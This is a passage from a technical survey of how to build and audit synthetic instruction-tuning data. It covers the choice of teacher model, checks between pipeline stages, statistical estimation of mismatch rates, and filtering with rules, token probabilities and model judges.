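Replacing a weak teacher usually helps. The 10% gain in *Self-Instruct* came from new outputs alone, and Ma and colleagues saw a larger effect with human instructions. Their student scored 6.82 on MT-Bench when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, compared with 4.15 when trained on the chatbots' original replies, even when a model had picked the best reply wherever there were several.

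Among good teacher models, a model's strength is a poor predictor of how well it teaches. In 2024, Xu and colleagues had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five student models on the answers. Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than the 27-billion-parameter version for almost every student. One student scored 14.9 when trained on Gemma-2-9b-it's answers and 5.7 when trained on GPT-4's. The researchers suspect that the judges marked down the shorter answers learned from GPT-4, which would mean the gap partly reflects how the test was judged.

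Success is more clearly defined in mathematics. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models write worked solutions to 5,000 problems, then trained five student models on each teacher's solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests for some of the teachers and two of the students.

| Teacher | Teacher's own accuracy | Qwen-2.5-3B after training | Qwen-3-14B after training |
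|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3% | 31.2% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 29.6% | 77.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 22.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5% | 34.2% | 74.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7% | 18.2% | 54.1% |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0% | 30.6% | 68.8% |

The smaller student learned more from Qwen-3-8B than from DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 80 times larger. The last two teachers are about equally accurate, but their students' results differ widely.

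Wrong answers don't fully explain such results. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained students only on questions that all nine teachers had answered correctly, and the more accurate teachers still didn't consistently produce better students. So a pair can have no mismatch and still be poor training material for a particular student.

Both teams tried to predict which answers suit a student. Yang and colleagues use the student's own probabilities to calculate

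$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k})}$$

A token's rank is 1 if the student considers it the most likely next token, 2 if second most likely, and so on. A low ratio (RSR) indicates text that the student would be unlikely to write, but whose tokens are still among its leading candidates. The ratio correlated strongly with the students' results, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 in absolute value. Hu and colleagues prefer answers that they estimate would require less change to the student. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, their method gave an average score of 60.3, compared with 46.9 for RSR. No rule for choosing answers is settled yet, and neither measure checks whether an answer is right. A developer should first remove wrong answers, then train the student on small samples from a few teachers and compare the results.

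The best teacher can also depend on the stage of training and the language. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on small models, found that a smaller teacher worked better during pretraining and a more capable one during post-training. Ma and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and the much smaller Gemma-2-27B-IT answer the same instructions in English and in a Japanese translation. Students trained on the Llama answers did better in English, while those trained on the Gemma answers did better in Japanese by 0.6 to 1.4 points, although Gemma itself led Llama by only 0.3 points on the Japanese test.

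A stronger model doesn't always write better instructions, either. *Ask to Distill* (2026) studies a method in which the student model is trained on its own answers to synthetic questions, with guidance from the teacher model. On coding tasks, training a model to write questions for the particular student and teacher helped more than having the teacher write them.

### Number of fields

Each extra field in an example is another part that has to match the rest. *Ensemble-Instruct* (Lee, Sultan and colleagues, 2023) made instruction data with models of at most 40 billion parameters, and one of the researchers checked 140 finished examples by hand. Of the 100 with only an instruction and an output, 77% were good, compared with 55% of the 40 that also had an input. With samples this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

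Lee and colleagues built separate chains for tasks with and without an input, each with its own examples in the prompt. Dropping the input field would remove tasks such as summarising or correcting a given text, and moving the input into the instruction wouldn't make the task easier, because the model would still have to invent the text. With two of the same models, the original Self-Instruct method produced 84% of its pairs without an input, because those were easier to generate, while the separate chains gave a nearly even split. A small student model scored 28.5 with data from the original method and 33.6 with data from the separate chains. The score rose to 38.3 when the chain also compared answers from several models and dropped examples on which the models disagreed too much.

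The same experiments show that inventing a task and answering it are different skills. FLAN-UL2, an instruction-tuned model, scored 77.5 on a standard test of following instructions, while Falcon, a base model, scored 12.7. But Falcon produced 72 valid results and FLAN-UL2 none when Lee and colleagues used each model to write 100 instructions and then an input and output for every instruction. They therefore used models like Falcon to invent the tasks and models like FLAN-UL2 to provide further answers.

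### Checks between stages

A check directly after the instruction stage stops bad instructions before later stages process them. Honovich and colleagues ran three simple checks before generating any output. They removed results with a missing field, copies of the examples in the prompt, and duplicates.

Figures in *Magpie* show how much time such checks can save. On a server with four GPUs, generating a million instructions with Llama-3-70B-Instruct took 3.5 hours, and generating the responses took 150. Suppose 20% of instructions are unusable and the developer wants a million pairs with usable instructions. The chain must write 1.25 million instructions either way, which takes 4.4 hours.

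| | Check after the responses | Check after the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions written | 1.25 million | 1.25 million |
| Responses written | 1.25 million | 1 million |
| Time before the cost of checking | 191.9 hours | 154.4 hours |

The early check saves 37.5 hours if it catches every bad instruction. In general, it pays for itself when

$$b\,d\,C > c$$

where *b* is the share of bad instructions, *d* the share of those that the check catches, *C* the cost of all later stages for one item, and *c* the cost of one check. Here a response takes 0.54 seconds of server time, so a perfect check is worth running if it takes less than about 0.11 seconds. A short verdict from a small model may meet that limit, while a long analysis from a large one may not. With more stages after the check, *C* is higher and a more expensive check can be worthwhile.

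An early check can also be strict without wasting much work. If it wrongly rejected a tenth of the good instructions in this example, replacing them would take only about half an hour of extra writing, plus the time to check the new ones. The greater danger is that it consistently rejects certain kinds of instruction, such as long or unusual ones, and leaves a dataset of easy tasks. Developers can watch for this by comparing the mix of tasks before and after the check.

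*Magpie* applies its filters to finished pairs. Several of these filters, including the quality and difficulty ratings and the near-duplicate test, use only the instruction, so a developer could run them before the 150 hours of response generation.

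## Measuring the mismatch rate of a dataset

A developer who has changed a chain can check whether the change worked by having people read a random sample of the finished pairs. Such an audit estimates the mismatch rate, the share of pairs in the dataset that are mismatches. It has six steps:

1. Draw pairs at random from the version of the dataset that the student will train on.
2. Group them by type of task.
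3. Write a rubric with one question for each stage of the chain.
4. Have at least two people label every pair without seeing each other's labels.
5. Have them discuss the pairs they disagree on and settle on a label.
6. Report the rate for each stage and each type of task, with an interval.

The mismatch rate depends on which version of the dataset is measured, because filtering changes it. *QUEST* (2026) describes training data for AI agents that research questions on the web. Many of the tasks come with a program that grades the answer. Graduate students checked 50 of these programs before the last filter and found that 6 departed from the grading criteria. In the final dataset, reviewers found such faults in 3 of 100.

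### The rubric

Checking each stage separately shows which stage to work on. *When2Call* (2025) describes a dataset for testing and training models on when to use a tool. Its makers read early versions and made a checklist of every error they saw. Each time they revised the prompts, they checked 50 examples of each type. In the final version, 94% of 150 answers were sound, but only 82% of 100 questions were, so further work on the answers would have gained little.

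In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had people label 6,000 synthetic mathematics questions and answers. Annotators had to solve each problem before judging it, which helps keep them from being persuaded by a fluent but wrong solution. They then marked only the earliest fault in each pair. A developer who plans to repair pairs needs a label for every stage, so that later faults are recorded too.

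The rubric also has to specify the unit being counted. For *PRISM* (2026), a model listed the instructions contained in prompts, and an annotator who checked 50 of these lists found 176 of their 180 items (97.8%) fully correct. The four faulty items could be in anywhere from one to four lists, so the share of faultless lists is between 92% and 98%. Wu and colleagues tested their method of choosing solutions on existing programming problems with known answers. The chosen solutions failed 7.85% of the tests on average, but 15% of the solutions failed at least one test.

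### Agreement between annotators

If few pairs are faulty, two annotators will agree on most of them even if they work carelessly. Two people who each mark a random 5% of pairs as faulty agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa correct for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Liang and colleagues report kappas of 0.87 to 0.88 for their simpler problems and 0.72 to 0.76 for the harder ones. *QUEST* reports agreement above 95% without a kappa. If its annotators passed 97% of items, chance alone would give 94% agreement, so the reported agreement is weak evidence that they applied the criteria in the same way.

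High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that the labels are right. Two people can overlook the same error, and discussion helps only if one of them has noticed it.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues made the judgement easier by asking for comparisons. They took 300 Alpaca pairs that were missing from the version volunteers had corrected, and matched each with the most similar pair in that version. Three annotators, who didn't know which version either pair came from, chose between "A is better", "B is better", "the same" and "I don't know". Their guidelines were to be lenient and ignore differences in formatting. For example, for a request to name the most popular song released in 2020, "Blinding Lights" was better than "The Box", which came out in 2019 and so is wrong however popularity is measured.

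The annotators labelled the pairs individually and then met to discuss them. A pair counted as faulty only if all three agreed that the other one was clearly better. The team chose discussion over a majority vote because a vote would have kept some oversights that the annotators corrected only in the meeting. But this meant the team couldn't reliably estimate agreement. Saving the individual labels before the meeting would avoid this problem.

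This procedure can't give a mismatch rate for Alpaca. It started from pairs that volunteers had singled out, and it only identifies the better of two pairs, so two equally bad ones count as no fault. More than 48,000 other pairs have no label. The procedure was meant to build a benchmark for error detectors, which needs clear examples of both faulty and sound pairs. For the same reason, the 30.5% share of wrong answers in *MathDebugger* is not an estimate for synthetic mathematics data in general. *MathDebugger* uses answers from models of very different ability and keeps only those with at most one typical error.

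### Intervals and sample size

A sample gives only an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far chance in the draw could have moved it. For a share *p̂* found in *n* labels, the usual approximation is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

In *Self-Instruct*, 54% of 200 sampled pairs were sound. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200), or 0.069, so the interval runs from about 47% to 61%. This interval doesn't account for labelling mistakes, which affect a large sample as much as a small one.

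The size of the dataset makes little difference to the number of labels needed. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) examines a public collection of 117,739 code changes with reviewers' comments. A margin of five percentage points required 383 labels, and an infinitely large collection would have required 385. A small sample leaves a wide interval. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports clear factual errors in 11 of 40 training answers. That is 27.5%, with an interval from 16% to 43%. A model rather than a person checked the answers.

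The approximation fails when errors are rare. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a manual check of 100 examples found no errors, for which the formula gives a rate of 0% with no margin of error. But if the true rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, therefore recommend exact intervals, which are calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of errors.

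They calculate that for a batch of 1,000 items, 100 labels give intervals of about 5% ± 4 and 10% ± 5.5 percentage points. With 200 labels, the margins are 2.75 and 3.75 points, and the two intervals still overlap. To decide between the two rates, a developer can set a limit on the number of faulty pairs in the sample and accept the dataset if the count stays within it. The table shows how often this rule gives the wrong decision for a large dataset.

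| Labels | Accept if faulty pairs number at most | Chance of rejecting a dataset with a 5% rate | Chance of accepting a dataset with a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 13% | 21% |
| 200 | 14 | 8% | 9% |
| 300 | 21 | 5% | 5% |

About 300 labels are enough to distinguish a mismatch rate of 5% from one of 10%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. Comparing two datasets takes more labels because both rates are uncertain. If the rates are 5% and 10%, about 435 labels from each dataset give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

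Manufacturers call this kind of rule acceptance sampling. Klie and colleagues show that it needs fewer labels if the annotator checks items one at a time and stops as soon as the result is clear. They tested this on news text in which 6.4% of sentences had labelling errors, with 2% as the acceptable rate and 5% as the unacceptable one. Stopping early took 98 labels on average, compared with 278 for a fixed sample. The method gives a decision to accept or reject the data rather than an estimate of the rate, so it suits a chain that produces data in batches.

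### Rates for different kinds of task

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, audited 800 items, 200 each from Self-Instruct, Unnatural Instructions, a cleaned version of Alpaca, and GPT-4-LLM, whose outputs came from GPT-4. They used four error labels:

- incomprehensible instruction
- inconsistent input, such as a single statement where the instruction calls for a list of sentences to search
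- inconsistent output, such as "(a)" in reply to a request for a list of countries
- incorrect output, which has the right form but the wrong content

They also marked each task as closed if it has a specific, objective answer, or open if it is exploratory, subjective or creative. Closed tasks had more errors. Part of the gap may come from the labelling, since a wrong answer is easier to recognise when only one answer is right. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the review, which its discussion gives as "over 500" instructions, with more than 100 errors. It is plausible that closed tasks have more errors, but the audit is weak evidence for the exact size of the gap.

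A single overall rate hides the gap between closed and open tasks. Suppose that 40% of closed tasks and 10% of open tasks are faulty in each of two datasets. If half the tasks in the first dataset and a fifth of those in the second are closed, their overall rates are 25% and 16%. The second looks better, although the chain that made it is no more accurate on either kind of task. A developer could lower the overall rate just by generating fewer closed tasks, but the student would then get less practice at arithmetic and factual questions.

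A simple random sample of 200 from the second dataset would contain only about 40 closed tasks, and their error rate would have a margin of 15 points. Sampling 100 tasks of each kind reduces this to 10 points. The overall rate then has to weight each kind by its share of the dataset:

$$0.2 \times 40\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 16\%$$

Its margin is about five points, the same as for the simple random sample, so the better estimate for closed tasks costs almost nothing.

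### Correcting a model judge's estimate

A model judge can check every pair, but the share it flags is not the mismatch rate. The judge misses some faulty pairs and flags some sound ones. Its sensitivity, *s*ₑ, is the share of faulty pairs that it flags (also called recall), and its specificity, *s*ₚ, is the share of sound pairs that it passes. If *π* is the true mismatch rate, the flagged share is

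$$f = s_e\,\pi + (1 - s_p)(1 - \pi)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that solving this equation for *π* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{f + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% flags 1,600 of 10,000 pairs. The estimated mismatch rate is (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%. This means 1,000 pairs are mismatched. The judge flagged 700 of them, along with 900 of the 9,000 sound pairs.

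Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from pairs that people have labelled, and uncertainty about them widens the interval. The correction can therefore make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. If people label 200 randomly sampled pairs and find 20 faulty, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, compared with about 4.2 points for an estimate from the same labels without the judge.

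Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when a judge helps. Their condition implies that the cleaner a dataset is, the better a judge has to be to be worth using for this purpose. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the pairs are faulty, 93% when a tenth are, and 96% when a twentieth are. None of seven judges met the condition when predicting users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers on the site Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

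When the human labels are a random sample of the dataset itself, another method, PPI++, uses both sources. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives it in a form equivalent to

$$\hat{\pi} = h + \lambda\,(f - f_h)$$

where *h* is the mismatch rate that people found in the sample, *f*ₕ is the share of the sample that the judge flagged, and *λ* is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If the judge flagged more of the sample than of the whole dataset, the sample probably contains too many faulty pairs, and the formula lowers the estimate. In the example above, the best weight is about 0.4 and the margin falls to about 3.6 points. The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that it still works if the labelled set has a different share of faulty pairs, for instance because the developer added known faults to it, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

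The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's *J*, so it breaks down when *J* is close to zero, as it is for a judge that guesses. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge biology answers written by Gemma 3 12B and measured a *J* of 0.09, which would multiply any error in the flagged share by about eleven. For biology answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, the same judge's *J* was 0.38. Sensitivity and specificity measured on one teacher's outputs may therefore be wrong for another's. In Fiedler's tests, using the same values for two models sometimes reversed their order, with an interval that made the wrong result look certain.

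Suppose the judge's specificity in the earlier example is 85% on the new dataset, but the developer still uses 90%. The judge now flags 20.5% of pairs, and the formula gives a mismatch rate of 17.5%, although the true rate is still 10%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists the assumption that these error rates carry over to new data as a limitation of its own correction. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8% on 164 labelled pairs of comments, and the study then applied these figures to 65,704 pairs.

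Precision can't take the place of sensitivity. In *VersaPRM* (2025), people agreed with a model's verdict on 83% of the reasoning chains it had marked correct and 70% of those it had marked incorrect. These are shares of the chains the model marked each way, whereas the formula uses shares of the chains that are truly correct or truly incorrect. The precision of the judge in the example rises from 44% when 10% of pairs are faulty to 75% when 30% are, even though its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

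When a judge flags nothing, the data may be clean or the judge may have missed the faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of conversations with transaction agents that reported no faults in one batch, although people had found that it caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. That fifth is a share of the kinds of fault, but the formula needs a share of the faulty turns in the conversation. A developer can also get a result of zero by accident, by measuring a dataset with the same judge that filtered it. In the example, removing all the flagged pairs leaves 8,400 pairs, of which 300 (3.6%) are faulty, and the judge has already passed all 300.

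### Recent audits

Most audits from 2025 and 2026 report a higher share of sound data than the early audits did. The intervals in the table assume a random sample.

| Dataset | What people checked | Sound | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct (2022) | Every part of 200 pairs | 54% | 47–61% |
| Unnatural Instructions (2022) | Every part of 200 pairs | 56.5% | 50–63% |
| *When2Call* | 100 questions | 82% | 73–88% |
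| *When2Call* | 150 answers | 94% | 89–97% |
| X-Coder, from Wu and colleagues | Solutions to 150 programming tasks | 87.3% | 81–92% |
| *QUEST* | Final answers to 100 objective tasks | 100% | 96–100% |

The two early audits required every part of a pair to be sound, while the newer rows cover one part each. *QUEST* gives enough detail to calculate a combined figure. Its reviewers found faults in at most four of 100 objective tasks and eight of 100 open-ended ones, so at least 96% and 92% were sound throughout. These rates follow heavy filtering, which cut the objective tasks from 17,000 to 5,934 before the final selection. Some examples took more than an hour to check.

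*Agent-R²* (2026), which covers synthetic office work, shows how much the mismatch rate depends on the definition of a match. In a manual audit of 100 examples, 99.8% of the individual grading criteria were valid, but only 86% of the questions fully matched the workflow they came from. The other 14 questions were on the right topic and would all have passed under a looser rubric, but they had faults such as leaving out a cross-check or changing the document that the worker should produce.

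Mathematics has a similar difficulty. *RV-Syn* (2025) re-examined solutions in its own data that had been marked as wrong and found that most had the correct final answer and only minor errors in the steps. These are mismatches if the student model trains on the steps, but not if it trains only on the answer. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (2025) reports an average score of 4.83 for how well edited code matched its instruction. An average can't be converted into an error rate, because a few useless edits and many slightly flawed ones can produce the same score.

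Human-written data can also show a high mismatch rate in such audits. In the code-review collection, two reviewers judged 184 of 383 pairs (48%) to be misaligned. They asked whether each pair could teach a model to write actionable comments from the code change alone, so a sensible comment that relied on other knowledge of the project could fail.

A developer can't rely on published mismatch rates to tell whether a new chain is better than an old one. It is safer to draw a few hundred pairs from each chain's dataset, mix them, and have the same people label them all with the same rubric, without telling them which chain made which pair.

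## Filtering with rules, model probabilities and model judges

An audit estimates how many pairs in a dataset are mismatched, but it finds only the ones in its sample, so removing the rest requires an automatic filter. Filters that run code or compare answers work only for tasks with a checkable result. For other pairs, developers use rules about the text, the probabilities that a model assigns to the output, or the verdicts of a model judge. Rules need almost no compute, probabilities require a training run with a small model, and judges require at least one model call per pair.

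A filter's recall is its sensitivity, and its precision is the share of flagged pairs that are truly faulty.

### Rules

Most rule filters remove empty outputs, duplicates, texts of unusual length, and instructions that mention things the student can't handle. *SeRL* excludes instructions containing words such as "picture", "file", "map" and "plot", and requires instructions to have between 3 and 150 words. These rules catch a request to describe a missing picture if it contains the word "picture", but would miss "Describe the scene shown above". They would also remove a valid arithmetic problem about distances on a map.

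Rules work best on leftovers from the generation process, which tend to look alike. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares the human and synthetic training data that a fixed budget can buy. The models in its chain kept opening their texts with lines such as "Here's a Reddit-style post", despite instructions not to, and pattern matching was enough to remove them. This cleaning, together with length limits and a filter for near-duplicates, removed about half of the raw outputs. Many of those were probably correct, since a long or repetitive answer can still match its instruction.

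Thresholds that suit one kind of text can be badly wrong for another. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, lists the effect of its filtering rules on each data source. The default settings would have removed 29.0% of an existing instruction dataset. With thresholds set separately for each family of tasks, the rules removed 0.1%, and a model judge then removed 21%. If the judge was broadly right, the rules with separate thresholds caught almost none of the faults.

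A model can also choose the thresholds. In *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026), a model looks at the data and sets the permitted lengths, the minimum ratio of output to instruction length, and a list of phrases that indicate a refusal, such as "sorry" or "As an AI". An ordinary program then applies these settings to every pair. This takes little compute, but the rules are still crude. A ban on "sorry" would remove letters of apology and correct replies that ask for a missing attachment.

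Rules usually come first because they reduce the number of pairs that need checks that take more compute. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model, describes using rules to remove endlessly repetitive text, then specialised models to remove unnatural mixtures of languages. Like the rules in *Self-Instruct*, these steps don't test whether an output is correct.

### Model probabilities

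A model trained on mostly sound pairs should find many wrong outputs surprising. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used this idea to rank pairs by how likely they were to contain an error. They trained a model on the whole dataset, faults included, and recorded the probability it gave to each token of each target output during every epoch, or pass through the data. The best of their four scores was the average probability with its sign reversed:

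$$P_\mu = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}p_{e,l}$$

Here *E* is the number of epochs, *L* the number of tokens in the output, and *p* the probability of token *l* in epoch *e*. A higher score means a more suspicious pair. The second-best score was perplexity, averaged over the epochs:

$$\text{PPL} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p_{e,l}\right)$$

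Because perplexity is calculated from the logarithms of token probabilities, a single very unlikely token can raise it a lot. Suppose an output has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.9 and one with 0.001. Its average probability is 0.81 and its perplexity is about 2.2. If all ten tokens had a probability of 0.5, the average would be 0.5 and the perplexity 2.0. A filter based on perplexity would therefore treat the first output as more suspicious than the second, and a filter based on average probability would do the opposite. One wrong digit in a long, otherwise predictable explanation barely changes the average.

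One of the other two scores used the least likely token, and the other used the gap between the target token and the most likely alternative. Averaged over the three test datasets, both performed close to chance for most model sizes.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured the rankings by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. A ranking that puts every faulty pair before every sound one scores 100%, and a random ranking scores about the same as the percentage of pairs that are faulty. The researchers tested four sizes of T5, an older language model from Google.

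| Dataset | Faults | Chance | Average probability, best model size | Average probability, base-size model | Perplexity, base-size model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Pool of Prompts (P3) | Planted | 50.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% | 76.1% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Natural | 34.9% | 48.1% | 42.4% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Natural | 45.1% | 55.4% | 51.9% | 53.7% |

A developer with an unlabelled dataset can't tell which model size will work best. The smallest model did best on P3 and Alpaca but scored 30.3% on Super-NaturalInstructions, worse than chance. Weber-Genzel and colleagues recommend starting with the base size. With that model, average probability beat chance by only about seven points on each dataset with natural faults.

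The planted faults were easier to detect because in most of them the output no longer matched the instruction. The researchers emptied some outputs, swapped others between pairs, replaced others with text from a weaker model, and cut some prompts in half. Almost any language model assigns a low probability to an answer that belongs to a different question. Natural faults are more plausible. For example, text-davinci-003 presumably gave a fairly high probability to its wrong answer of 6.4 for the mean of five numbers, and another model may do the same.

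Systematic faults are also hard to detect with model probabilities. If every label in a task is reversed, the model learns the reversed rule during training and no longer gives those labels a low probability. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues scored whole tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions by the median perplexity of their pairs, average precision was 69.3%, compared with 48.1% for single pairs. They don't give the chance level for whole tasks, so the real gain may be smaller.

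Results also varied by type of fault. For Alpaca pairs with missing or unclear information in the input, average precision was 72.2% against a chance level of 48.0%. For factual and arithmetic errors, it was 55.7% against 29.8%. These two figures rest on only 13 and 14 faulty pairs, respectively. For noise, such as the stray words "No input required", average precision was 49.8% against 48.4%, so the ranking barely beat chance on the faults that rules catch most easily. Rankings this weak are better for choosing which pairs people should read first than for deleting pairs automatically.

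### AlpaGasus

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT as a model judge to filter Alpaca. They asked it to rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5 and kept pairs that scored at least 4.5. This left 9,229 of 52,002 pairs, or 18%.

GPT-4 rated students trained on these pairs above students trained on all of Alpaca on four sets of test instructions. On 160 prompts, human raters preferred the answer from the student trained on the filtered pairs 63 times and the other student's 33 times, with 64 ties. Students trained on 9,000 random pairs did worse than those trained on the filtered pairs, so the gain didn't come simply from using less data. But training on all of Alpaca gave better results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The smaller of two students scored 40.9 with all the data, 38.8 with the filtered pairs and 36.9 with the random pairs.

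The experiment shows that the selection helped, but it isn't evidence that 82% of Alpaca is faulty. Lowering the threshold to 4.0 kept about 39,000 pairs, so roughly 30,000 pairs, more than half the dataset, had ratings between the two thresholds. The student trained on those 39,000 pairs beat the one trained on all the data on only two of the four test sets. The strict filter also kept only 2,996 of about 15,000 pairs in Dolly, which people wrote. A rating from 0 to 5 mixes correctness with other qualities, and a small change in the threshold can remove most of a dataset.

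### Six criteria for tool data

Iskander and colleagues replaced the single rating with six yes-or-no criteria for tool-use data. The first three apply to the instruction and the last three to the sequence of calls.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Specificity | The instruction contains every detail needed to fulfil it |
| Coherence | Its requests are related and come in a sensible order |
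| Solvability | The available tools can fulfil it |
| Parameter alignment | The values in the calls come from the instruction, with none missing or invented |
| Sufficiency | The calls cover everything the instruction asks for |
| Minimality | There are no unnecessary calls |

Asking ChatGPT directly worked badly for three of these. In a test against human labels for ToolBench, ChatGPT found only 36% of the instructions with missing details when asked about specificity, and it was right 54% of the time. The researchers therefore had it list the details each request needed, then copy each value from the instruction or mark it as missing. An instruction failed if anything was missing. Recall rose to 84% and accuracy to 74%.

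For parameter alignment, comparing the extracted values with those in the calls raised recall from 71% to 92%. For coherence, having ChatGPT judge whether each sentence followed logically from the one before raised recall from 46% to 77%. These tasks probably help because the model has to examine each detail before reaching a verdict. Direct questions were still used for the other three criteria, where recall on ToolBench was 78% for solvability, 63% for minimality and 60% for sufficiency.

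A pair failed overall if it failed any of the six criteria. To test this combined verdict, the researchers labelled 50 pairs from each dataset by hand. The judge had a precision of 89% and a recall of 95% on ToolBench, and 74% and 90% on ToolAlpaca. Combining the criteria helps recall, since a judge that misses one fault may detect another in the same pair, but it also makes sound pairs more likely to fail by mistake.

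The team also tried scoring each pair by how useful it is as an example. They wrote seven test requests for ten simple tools, put one training pair into the prompt as a worked example, and had the model they planned to train answer the requests. The pair's score was the average similarity between these answers and the correct calls. This in-context score takes less compute because it runs on a small model, but it agreed only partly with the human labels.

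Finally, the researchers trained students on subsets of the data filtered in different ways. The subsets had 10,000 pairs for ToolBench and 2,000 for ToolAlpaca. The table shows how often each student fulfilled the test requests.

| Training data | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 35% | 48% |
| Lowest in-context scores | 24% | 48% |
| Highest in-context scores | 43% | 54% |
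| Passed the three instruction criteria | 49% | 52% |
| Passed all six criteria | 52% | 54% |
| Passed all six, with high in-context scores | 54% | 55% |
| Full training set (73,000 or 4,200 pairs) | 45% | 56% |

On ToolBench, training on 10,000 filtered pairs gave better results than training on 73,000 unfiltered ones. The margin of error is four to five percentage points, so the advantage over random pairs is clear. But some of that advantage may come from the test, because the researchers had repaired or removed test requests that failed the same instruction criteria. On ToolAlpaca, which initially had fewer faults, the margin of error is about ten points and none of the differences is reliable.

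Most of the gain on ToolBench came from filtering the instructions. The judge approved the calls in only about 30% of the pairs whose instructions it had approved. The student trained on pairs with approved instructions therefore learned mostly from rejected call sequences, yet it came within three points of the student trained only on pairs that passed every check. Some rejected sequences were merely longer than necessary, which may do little harm.

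### Faults that remain after filtering

A filter with high recall can still leave many faulty pairs if most of the dataset was faulty at the start. The judge flagged 84% of ToolBench, or 840 of every 1,000 pairs, which leaves 160. At 89% precision, about 748 of the flagged pairs are faulty. If recall is 95%, there are about 748 / 0.95 = 787 faulty pairs in total, so about 39 of the 160 kept pairs are faulty.

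| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 748 | 39 | 787 |
| Sound | 92 | 121 | 213 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

So about a quarter of the kept pairs (39 of 160) are still faulty. The filter has also thrown away 92 of the 213 sound pairs, or 43%. In general, if *f* is the flagged share, *p* the precision and *r* the recall, the share of faulty pairs among those that remain is

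$$\frac{f\,p\,(1-r)/r}{1-f}$$

For ToolAlpaca, where the judge flagged 44.8% of pairs, this gives about 7%. The judge's recall was lower there, but the kept data is cleaner because the data had fewer faults before filtering.

The estimate that a quarter of the kept pairs are faulty is very uncertain. The published results for the 50 ToolBench labels imply that the judge missed exactly two faulty pairs. At the same precision, one more miss would raise the estimate to 37%, and one fewer would lower it to 12%. A 95% interval for the recall runs from about 84% to 99%, so anywhere from 3% to about 90% of the kept pairs could be faulty. The calculation also assumes that the labelled pairs resemble the rest of the dataset, because precision depends on the share of faulty pairs.

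Labelling a random sample of the kept pairs gives a much better estimate of the remaining mismatch rate, without needing the filter's precision or recall. If 50 of 200 sampled pairs are faulty, the estimated rate is 25%, with a margin of error of six percentage points.

### Stricter and multiple judges

Newer pipelines use stronger judges, often with strict thresholds. In *DKL* (2026), a study of teaching models the contents of books, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated question-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the filter kept only those rated 10. Even this threshold removed only about 71% of the ill-formed pairs that people had identified. The filter cut one book's test set from 425 pairs to 313 and another's from 2,269 to 1,554.

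A strict judge may also reject a lot of good data. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) used GPT-5 to check whether questions matched their database queries. People agreed with 70% of its verdicts on 30 items, and the disagreements suggested that it was too strict. Losing good examples is more acceptable when building a test set, as that study was, than when building training data on rare kinds of task.

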